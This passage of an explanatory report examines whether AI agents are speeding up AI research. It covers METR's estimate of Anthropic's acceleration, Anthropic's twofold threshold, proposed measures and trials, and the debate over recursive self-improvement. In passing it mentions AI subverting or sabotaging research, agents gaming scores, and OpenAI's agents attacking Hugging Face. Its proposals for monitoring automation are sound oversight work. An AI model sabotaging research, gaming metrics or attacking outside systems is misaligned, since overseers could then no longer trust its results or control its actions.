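The studies also help show which parts of research taste agents lack. Coming up with plausible ideas does not seem to be the main problem. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study with more than 100 language researchers, found that AI-generated ideas already received high ratings as written proposals. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers also thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

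When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large set of detailed ideas in advance, many sounded principled but did not work. The agents did much better with a vague direction and the freedom to change their plans as results came in. Wen and colleagues ran these comparisons informally during development, so the results are weaker evidence than those of the main experiment.

The agents working on unpublished questions were also poor at recognising dead ends and at judging which results to trust. They abandoned promising ideas after small tests, then spent days on weaker ones. These studies provide little evidence about whether agents know which problems matter, because people chose or approved every problem. An agent that did well in all of them might still be unable to set a laboratory's research agenda.

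Wen and colleagues question how much research taste matters if agents can try enough different approaches. An elegant method may work less well than a simple one, and running both shows which is better. This argument is good when a test takes 30 minutes on one GPU, but much weaker when it requires training a large model for weeks.

Some research also has no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A laboratory would then wrongly believe it had made its next model safe. The exaggerated and unsupported claims in the papers above make this a realistic concern, although reviewers caught many of those errors.

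Wen and colleagues expect the main work of human safety researchers to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing scores that agents can improve without gaming them. For now, people probably have to do most of this design work, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of the work on frontier models depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score.

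## Whether AI is making AI progress faster

An agent's success on a test problem speeds up AI progress only if the result gets into a model that a company trains. Companies have traced a few such results into their models. Researchers have also measured whether models are improving faster overall, as they eventually should if the feedback loop is strong.

### Contributions to real models

AlphaEvolve, a Google agent, is one of the clearest cases of AI speeding up AI development. It made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. A kernel is a small program that a chip runs over and over, and this one multiplies large tables of numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the original kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even a much faster version could not have saved more than that.

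Google knows which agent found the change, where it was used and how much time it saved. The feedback loop is also complete, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and its work helped train a Gemini model. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1% gain amounts to about three days of a laboratory's progress.

Google can use the faster kernel in every later training run, but the saving compounds only if it leads to a better Gemini that finds more savings than the old one would have. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 1% more efficiency is worth about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference too small to detect in the next agent's work.

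Small gains can still add up. About 110 separate gains of 1% would together triple efficiency. To judge whether AI is making progress faster, we need to know how many of a year's gains came from AI, and we can't learn that from a single traced case.

Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This could matter more than the 1% if the engineers spend the time they save on other research. According to daily.dev's summary of a 2026 update from Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve has since worked on circuit designs for Google's next AI chips, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one kind of model. Klarna's gain is far larger than Google's, probably because Google's software was already more efficient.

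OpenAI made a much broader claim in February 2026, when it said that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped create itself. This would be true whether early versions of the model had fixed a few scripts or halved the length of the project. To compare the claim with AlphaEvolve's 1%, we would need to know how much longer the project would have taken without the model, or how much worse the result would have been. We would need the same information about the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI's researchers developed with Codex. OpenAI has described that work more specifically, but it has not said how much the ideas improved the model.

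Tracing can also show that people deserve the credit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model improved faster than the earlier trend on the company's own version of the Epoch index. In a passage of the card posted on a forum by andsoitis, Anthropic attributes this to specific human advances "made without meaningful assistance from the models then available". Anthropic also found that early claims of large gains from AI inside the company had not held up. Staff credited the model with making them four times as productive, but research done by AI seems to have contributed little to the model's own development.

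### How fast AI is improving overall

Epoch AI's index began to rise faster after April 2024. It has since climbed about 14 to 16 points a year, with no further clear change in pace. AI labour is unlikely to explain the 2024 acceleration, which came before Anthropic launched Claude Code.

Growth in compute and ordinary algorithmic progress could produce the later trend without any help from AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With their elasticity of 6.5, that growth would add 9 to 10 points a year, and a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would add another 7. Together they would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained.

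This comparison depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the last column of the table shows each one in index points, converted with the same elasticity.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 2.6 |
| Pretraining of frontier-sized models | 2.5-fold | 6.0 |
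| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 7.1 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 8.1 |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 15.0 |

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is near the middle of the range. The tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with the index, because it would account for the whole rise and leave almost nothing for the growth in training compute to explain. Either the estimate is too high, or the conversion to index points is unreliable for recent models.

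The estimates vary so much partly because researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They work out how much a model improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from its extra training compute, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Suppose that matching a new model with last year's methods would take 12 times as much compute as last year's model used. If the company used 4 times as much to train the new model, its algorithms became 3 times as efficient, but if it used 6 times as much, they became only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, and that is when AI's contribution should have started to matter.

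If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, the yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, because two threefold gains would fit into one year. Published estimates of the yearly gain already differ by more than that. Someone who compared a threefold estimate from 2024 with a tenfold one from 2026 could easily mistake a change in method for a large acceleration.

### Why a trend does not reveal its cause

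If the index did start rising faster, AI labour would be only one possible cause. Laboratories were also quickly adding staff, chips and training data. Steady growth in these inputs would explain a steady trend, so a faster trend would require at least one of them to grow faster than before, or a new contribution such as AI labour.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Any acceleration in AI progress in 2026 could therefore come from the extra compute that this revenue paid for.

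Todd also shows how a total can accelerate when none of its parts does. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total. An index that tracks the best available model's score could start rising faster for a similar reason. Suppose company A's best model scores 150 and gains 12 points a year, while company B's scores 144 and gains 18. B catches up after one year, and from then on the top score rises by 18 points a year instead of 12, even though neither company has sped up.

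A steady trend is no better as evidence that AI isn't helping. If ideas get harder to find, AI may be making up for the added difficulty. Here is an invented example:

| Year | Points gained if people did all the research | AI multiplies the pace by | Points actually gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |

Suppose that by the third year AI has made progress 50% faster than it would have been, but research has become harder, so the index has still risen in a straight line. The index would look the same if research had not become harder and AI had contributed nothing. Anyone who claims that harder research offset AI's contribution therefore needs separate evidence that research became harder. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR found that the human effort behind each 1% gain stayed about the same, which is a small piece of evidence that research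 did not become harder.

The effects also arrive late. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January and starts training the next one in April. The January model can contribute at most three months of research to its successor's design, though it may also help during training. If the laboratory then keeps the successor for internal use until the autumn, an index of public models will miss the improvement for most of a year.

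### METR's estimate for Anthropic

This delay mattered a good deal at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

METR found that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

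This need not conflict with the steady public trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The unreleased models fit that account much less well because they continue the faster trend. With the recent internal models included, the estimate rose to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for one of its Haiku models.

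METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster. It attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, and says AI's contribution has grown over time. This is consistent with human advances explaining the improvement in Mythos Preview, because people may have started the faster trend and AI may have become its main cause during the year.

Ruling out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, considerably strengthens the case that AI is responsible. Experimental compute, staff and data remain possible explanations, and because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can only partly check how METR weighed them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers are significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Thezvi reports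 METR's overall estimate that progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, which is wider than the range for the index alone.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. This finding is limited to the tasks that agents do best and that laboratories can most easily train models on. Progress in choosing research questions or judging unclear results might not have sped up nearly as much.

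The Indian Express reports that people remain in control of the research, and that the acceleration comes largely from staff using AI as an assistant. METR sees some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

Self-reported productivity can be far from the pace of progress. In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if AI caused the whole rise in the index's growth rate, the staff's estimate would be more than six times the measured acceleration. Cadillac tasks and limited compute may explain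 part of the gap, and the index also leaves out some of what the staff produce.

Thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR therefore had no obvious bias toward finding it. Thezvi also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In an earlier METR study, from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record) gave 8%. METR's new estimate is for a different measure and is closer to a doubling, so it does not settle that forecast, but it makes those low probabilities look less reliable.

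### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Whether the true factor is slightly below or above 2 matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles risks from more capable models, includes a threshold for automated AI research. To judge whether a model has crossed it, Anthropic considers whether the model could substitute for its research staff and whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second test requires a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, so a single large jump or a doubling that came from buying more chips would not be enough.

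Anthropic's assessment includes a slope ratio, the recent yearly gain on its index divided by the earlier one. If models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, the ratio is 2. Anthropic then looks for the cause, and also considers what its staff see in daily use of the models. In the passage about Mythos Preview that andsoitis quotes, Anthropic says the size of the change in slope varied significantly when it used different data or a different method.

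A slope ratio compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, but measuring how much of the speedup is attributable to AI requires comparing the current pace with what it would be now without AI. Suppose the pace has risen from 10 points a year to 19, a ratio of 1.9. If extra staff and chips would have raised it to 12 without AI, AI's factor is 19 / 12, or about 1.6, which is below Anthropic's threshold. If ideas have become harder to find and the pace without AI would have fallen to 8, the factor is 19 / 8, or about 2.4, which is above the threshold. The earlier period also included some help from AI, which makes the ratio understate AI's total effect.

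Anthropic has concluded several times that it had not met the criterion. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the model "is not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again concluded that it had not met the criterion, though thezvi reports that the company put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

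Anthropic was already less certain in August. According to Webull, the company's Risk Report that month said that AI made internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to register improvement. Thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had also rewritten its threshold definitions in more detail, so its conclusions in different documents may address slightly different questions.

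METR read a private version of the August report that was more doubtful than the public one. Brinsa writes that its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

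METR's suggestion seems right. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the confidence interval for the later slope ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in a comment quoted by thezvi. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she says the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed already.

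Even a confirmed doubling would not show that progress will keep accelerating, because the pace could rise once and then level off. Thezvi suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The published factors of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not support this, because they are successive estimates of one change in pace and do not show how much each new model added. The first is a minimum, and the last is higher than the second because METR had data on more models.

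## Measurements that would be stronger evidence

METR's estimate of a near-doubling describes the pace of a whole company, so we cannot tell from it how much any one model contributed. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Laboratories could reduce this uncertainty by publishing figures they already have and by running an experiment to measure the effect directly.

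### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like to see. The biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes directly to research, for example the share of technical advances it produced.

Data on algorithmic efficiency would help test whether research is making the next model more capable. Publishing each new model's training compute would greatly improve this data, because outside estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also want efficiency estimates at several model sizes, because a method that saves compute on a large run may save much less on a small one. But even a perfect estimate of efficiency would not show whether people or AI found the gains.

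The share of advances produced by AI would be stronger evidence than its share of code. A laboratory could list the changes that distinguish a new model from the last one, train small versions without each change to measure its effect, and record who or what proposed it. Suppose AI proposed four of ten changes, but those four account for only 5% of the improvement. A report that AI produced 40% of the advances would then be misleading. Weighting each change by its effect would correct this, though it can still be hard to tell whose idea a change was. The measure could also overstate AI's contribution, because a human colleague might have found the same improvement a week later.

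### Why the research budget is informative

Suppose a laboratory divides a $100 million research budget into $60 million for experiments, $30 million for people and $10 million for running AI researchers. If moving a million dollars from people to AI would produce more research, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will move it. It will stop moving money when the last dollar spent in each category produces the same amount of research.

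At that point, 1% more AI labour costs $100,000. This is 0.1% of the budget, so it buys about 0.1% more research effort. The elasticity is therefore 0.1, the same as AI's share of spending:

> elasticity of research effort to an input = spending on that input / total research spending

AI's share of spending determines how much a rise in AI use increases research effort. If the share stays at 10%, a tenfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by about 26% (10<sup>0.1</sup> ≈ 1.26), compared with about 2% if it stays at 1%.

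The inference fails if a laboratory misjudges what AI is worth, because its budget then reflects what its managers believe. Cunningham and colleagues still consider that informative. I would trust a budget more than a survey answer, because a manager who is wrong wastes money. But managers, like programmers, can be too enthusiastic about agents.

Spending is also a poor measure of what experiments are worth when a laboratory cannot buy all the chips it wants. A company that would double its experiments if it could get the chips is spending less on them than they are worth. Internal prices can mislead too, if they leave out what the same chips could earn by serving customers.

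Finally, the share of spending shows only what a little more AI labour would add, so it doesn't measure how much the laboratory would lose without any. If agents became very cheap, their share could fall even as researchers came to depend on them completely.

### Fourteen measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. It rates how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be for the company.

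| Measure | What it would reveal | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Which tasks AI could take over | High | Low |
| AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests with an AI told to sabotage research | Whether oversight would catch it | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to watch AI | High | Low to moderate |
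| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast efficiency is improving | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Where people think AI helps | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences research direction | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing work to checking it | Moderate | Low to moderate |
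| Defects in AI's work | Whether review catches mistakes | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight AI needs | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people do the same work | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its compute | Whether more goes to internal AI work | Moderate to high | High |
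| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | High | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | How much autonomy the company allows | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only benchmarks and staff surveys have low sensitivity to disclosure, and companies already publish both. How a company divides its compute between internal AI use and customers would be much better evidence about the feedback loop. If both uses triple, the company may simply be growing, but if only internal use triples, AI is probably doing more of the research. The share of spending that goes to compute is less sensitive, but it includes experiments and training as well as AI labour, so a bigger training run would raise it too.

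Records of defects would help show whether AI's work adds to research progress. A company would take a random sample of code changes, data analyses and training logs, and record who reviewed each one, what faults emerged and how long they took to appear. To track how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. This would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may not want their employer to monitor them this way.

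Most of these measures describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could do nearly all of the research while the need for people to set its direction still limits progress. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures. Anthropic and OpenAI report several similar figures, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither has proposed thresholds at which it would limit automation.

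### A trial of the newer model against the older one

Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the benefits of extra capability but do not give a design. A laboratory could run such a trial each time it finishes a new model, before all its staff start using the model.

Each research team would first register the questions it plans to study. The laboratory would pair teams that do similar work and choose at random which team in each pair gets the newer model for eight weeks. The other team would use the older model, and then the two would swap. Every team would keep the same staff, quota of chips for experiments and budget for running AI.

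At the end of each period, the teams would submit their findings to graders who do not know which model each team used. The graders would repeat the experiments from new random starting points and on a larger model. Six months later, they would check which findings had held up and which the laboratory had adopted. The main outcome, chosen before the trial, could be the total gain in training efficiency from the surviving findings. An abandoned project would count as no gain, since otherwise a model could score well by helping people start many projects that go nowhere.

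The trial would estimate how much more progress a team makes with the newer model than with the older one. Suppose the models are four points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the 9% per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from Anthropic's survey, the newer model would raise progress about 1.4-fold. At their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, it would raise progress about 1.8-fold. (This assumes that findings grow in proportion to research effort.)

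The number of teams needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. The table gives rough numbers of teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It assumes that a strong team, one standard deviation above average, makes twice as much progress as an average one, and that a team's results in the two periods have a correlation of 0.5.

| What the trial has to tell apart | Teams needed if each uses one model | Teams needed if each uses both |
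|---|---|---|
| No gain and a 1.8-fold gain | 40 | 10 |
| No gain and a 1.4-fold gain | 130 | 30 |
| A 1.4-fold gain and a 1.8-fold gain | 240 | 60 |

The 130 employees in Anthropic's March poll would make about 32 teams of four. If all of them took part and swapped models, the trial could probably detect a 1.4-fold gain, but it would be hard to tell that from a 1.8-fold gain. The trial may need more teams, because many will have no surviving finding after eight weeks. Laboratories could combine several trials for a more precise estimate.

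Leaks between teams are probably the greatest danger. A researcher with the older model might use a tool that a colleague built with the newer one, which would make the models look more alike. A team that switches to the older model also keeps the code and ideas it developed with the newer one. Starting new research questions after the switch would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Staff may also try harder with a model they are excited about, and hiding its name may not stop them from recognising it. Refusals should be less of a problem here than in METR's trial, since nobody has to work without AI. Registering questions before the random assignment would stop people from saving their best projects for the newer model.

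The trial would slow the laboratory's research. If the newer model makes progress 1.4 times as fast, withholding it from half of the teams for 16 weeks would lose a little over two weeks of progress. That is a substantial loss for a company racing its competitors, but a laboratory that already introduces new models in stages could lose much less by choosing at random which teams get them first.

A trial with three successive models would show whether the second upgrade helped more per index point than the first. This would be the best evidence on whether the feedback loop is getting stronger, because every team would work at the same company, at the same time and with the same supply of chips.

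### Asking managers about researchers and compute

Such a trial would not show what happens if AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a laboratory could vary each team's budget for AI agents instead.

An even easier method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose people and compute are equally important and doubling both doubles progress. If neither can replace the other, doubling the researchers alone adds nothing. In a common intermediate case, it multiplies progress by about 1.4, and if they are perfect substitutes, by 1.5.

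No manager can reliably distinguish 1.4 from 1.5, so the survey could reveal a severe shortage of chips but not much else. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would separate the three cases better, with answers of 1, 5.5 and about 3.2, but few managers have experienced such a change. Managers who compete for staff and chips also have a reason to say that more of either would help.

### Who should measure

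Laboratories have to collect most of this data themselves, and their current scores show the problems with self-assessment. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation because it fears government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations run surveys with standard methods and that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions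 publicly but may not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access and publication rights.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares this arrangement to examiners working inside large banks, though the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, while Anthropic chose METR itself.

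OpenAI has done less. In November, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The projects described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but none measures how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research.

The access is also narrower than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz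 (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

#### Secrecy and verification

Companies have good reasons to protect some information. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Hackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of an API key (a password that lets software use a model), though it believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information.

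Competitors could not learn how to train a better model from most of the measures in this section. Some might reveal something about a company's strategy, but the company could reduce that risk by waiting six months to publish its figures. Industry averages offer only limited protection. If three laboratories publish an average, each can use its own figure to calculate the average of the other two.

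It would make sense for the laboratory to do the trial's research while an outside evaluator keeps the registered plan, assigns the models at random and checks the grading. The laboratory then could not quietly drop an outcome it disliked, and the evaluator could publish the trial's result without describing any of the research findings.

The evaluator would need enough time and staff. Outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

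Independence also requires more than refusing payment. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, but that companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). An evaluator that needs continued access has a reason to avoid conflict with those companies, although METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports in public.

The table compares the main kinds of measure, including those that companies already use.

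| Measure | Link it tests | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code share and lines merged | AI does the work | More code may add little to research |
| Automation scores and time records | AI does the work | People may delegate more without making faster progress |
| Staff surveys | AI's work adds to research progress | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Fixed tasks | AI's work adds to research progress | Much real research has no quick, reliable score |
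| AI's share of research spending | AI's work adds to research progress | Managers may misjudge AI's value or be unable to buy enough chips |
| Manager survey on doubling researchers and compute | AI's work adds to research progress when chips are scarce | Small errors in the answers change the conclusion |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Research progress makes the next model more capable | People may have found the gains |
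| AI's share of technical advances, weighted by effect | AI's research progress makes the next model more capable | People might soon have made the same advances |
| Randomised trial of two models | The more capable model adds more than the last one did | Tools and ideas leak between teams |
| Randomised trial of three successive models | Each upgrade adds more than the one before | Too few teams to measure the difference between upgrades |

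## The case for and against calling today's automation early recursive self-improvement

No laboratory has published a trial of successive models, so the debate over what to call the present situation rests on weaker evidence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", three months after his company had written that it was not there yet. In March, Nathan Lambert had called much the same developments "lossy self-improvement". A shared definition would settle some of these disagreements, but not those about what AI contributes at the laboratories today or what will happen next.

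### Is this different from earlier tools?

Better tools have always helped people build better tools. CSET, which held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025, reports that some observers find AI tools no more remarkable than modern programming languages, which replaced machine code, or spreadsheets, which replaced paper. According to Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Ramez Naam similarly argued years ago that machines designing machines would be a less radical change than it seems, because we already use our latest technology to design machines.

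The best reply comes from Chan and colleagues, who agree that past technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips run better chip-design software, but think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. By Amdahl's law, a tool that takes over 90% of the work on a project can speed it up far more than one limited to 20%. A faster spreadsheet still only does calculations, but each new generation of AI models takes on tasks that researchers used to do themselves, according to CSET.

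Even a growing share of automated work is not entirely new. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that computers have done more of the work of designing computers with each generation, and expected a dramatic change only when people are no longer involved. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does not require this for "recursive self-improvement", and applies the term to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it.

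So this disagreement is about definitions. On Forethought's, the computer industry has arguably been improving itself for decades.

### Incremental work and research taste

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark address the more serious objection that choosing the problems matters most and people still do that. They answer that most progress is incremental and Claude is good at incremental work, so it could do much of the work that advances the frontier without having a major idea of its own.

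They are probably right about the history, and the NanoGPT speedrun fits their account. But incremental work can still be hard to automate. Lambert writes in Interconnects that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage after pretraining, is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. An agent that raises a model's coding score by 2% might also make the model more likely to invent facts, and someone has to notice that side effect.

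So this dispute is partly a factual one about how much incremental progress comes from work that a quick test can judge. A laboratory could find out by checking which changes in its last model such a test would have picked out.

Favaro and Clark also say that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly. This partly weakens their argument, because a laboratory whose chips are already fully used gains little from agents that only propose more experiments.

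More boldly, they suggest that research taste may be one more skill that models fail at for a time and then acquire. Earlier models could not explain why a joke is funny or solve linguistic riddles, and later ones could. This is a forecast, and the comparison has a weakness. People can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, so developers can collect thousands of judgements to train on. But a judgement about which research direction deserves a year of work may take a year to check.

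Lambert expects models to level off at research, as he thinks they mostly have at writing, because there are too many possible directions and goals. Favaro and Clark similarly write that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would need a new idea.

In a May 2026 essay, Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement, so someone could accept or reject it without deciding whether today's partial automation counts as an early form.

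### Friction and the strength of the loop

Lambert's main objection is that friction grows as AI development becomes more complex. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence.

Lambert expects some of the friction to come from the agents themselves. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so adding more copies brings repetition. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of thinking of a useful change. If 30 agents think independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 96%, but if they all think alike, it is still 10%. Developers can reduce this repetition by assigning the agents different directions, as Wen and colleagues did.

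People are another source of friction. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but not many could come up with 300 to 400 tasks a day. This directly challenges the argument that acceleration will compound because each person steers ever more work. Anthropic's experience only partly supports him. Favaro and Clark report far more new ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so its staff do not seem to be running out of tasks, but their limited capacity to follow them up is still a source of friction.

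A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". This is the best objection to his argument, because some bottlenecks have already moved, as when companies handed much of their code review to AI. Favaro and Clark suggest that finding and fixing bottlenecks may be a skill that organisations improve at over time.

Lambert and Amodei disagree less about the present than their terms suggest. Lambert writes that the models "are performing self-improvement" but objects to the claim that the process feeds on itself without losing efficiency. They disagree more about the future. Lambert expects progress to look closer to linear in hindsight and warns that the bottom of every S-curve feels like an exponential. Favaro and Clark accept that the trends could be S-curves but consider a stall unlikely, because nothing they can measure has started to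 slow.

The absence of a bend is weak evidence, however. Suppose one quantity doubles every period, and another starts at the same rate but levels off at 100:

| Period | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |

After three doublings, the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 6%, which is smaller than the error in most measures of AI progress. By the time the difference is obvious, the S-curve has covered a good part of its range. Favaro and Clark's data therefore can't rule out Lambert's forecast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast doesn't rule it out either. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and doubts only that later years will bring ever larger ones.

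Naam's objection is empirical. He thinks the loop is far too weak to cause an explosion, citing how often agents fail at real research tasks. But agents that often fail can still speed up the people who check their work. METR's estimate is more direct evidence of how much AI adds to research, and it suggests a larger effect than Naam's charts do.

Naam may still be right about the threshold, since the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop well below it. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but their claim is about where the loop is heading, so it conflicts less with Naam's than it seems to. Nobody has measured the loop's strength well enough to say how far below the threshold it is.

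### Would better AI researchers be better at everything?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts more of the case for the label than Lambert does. He writes that AI systems "are starting to build themselves" and that each generation will be better than the last at building its successor. But he does not think that automating AI research would quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field.

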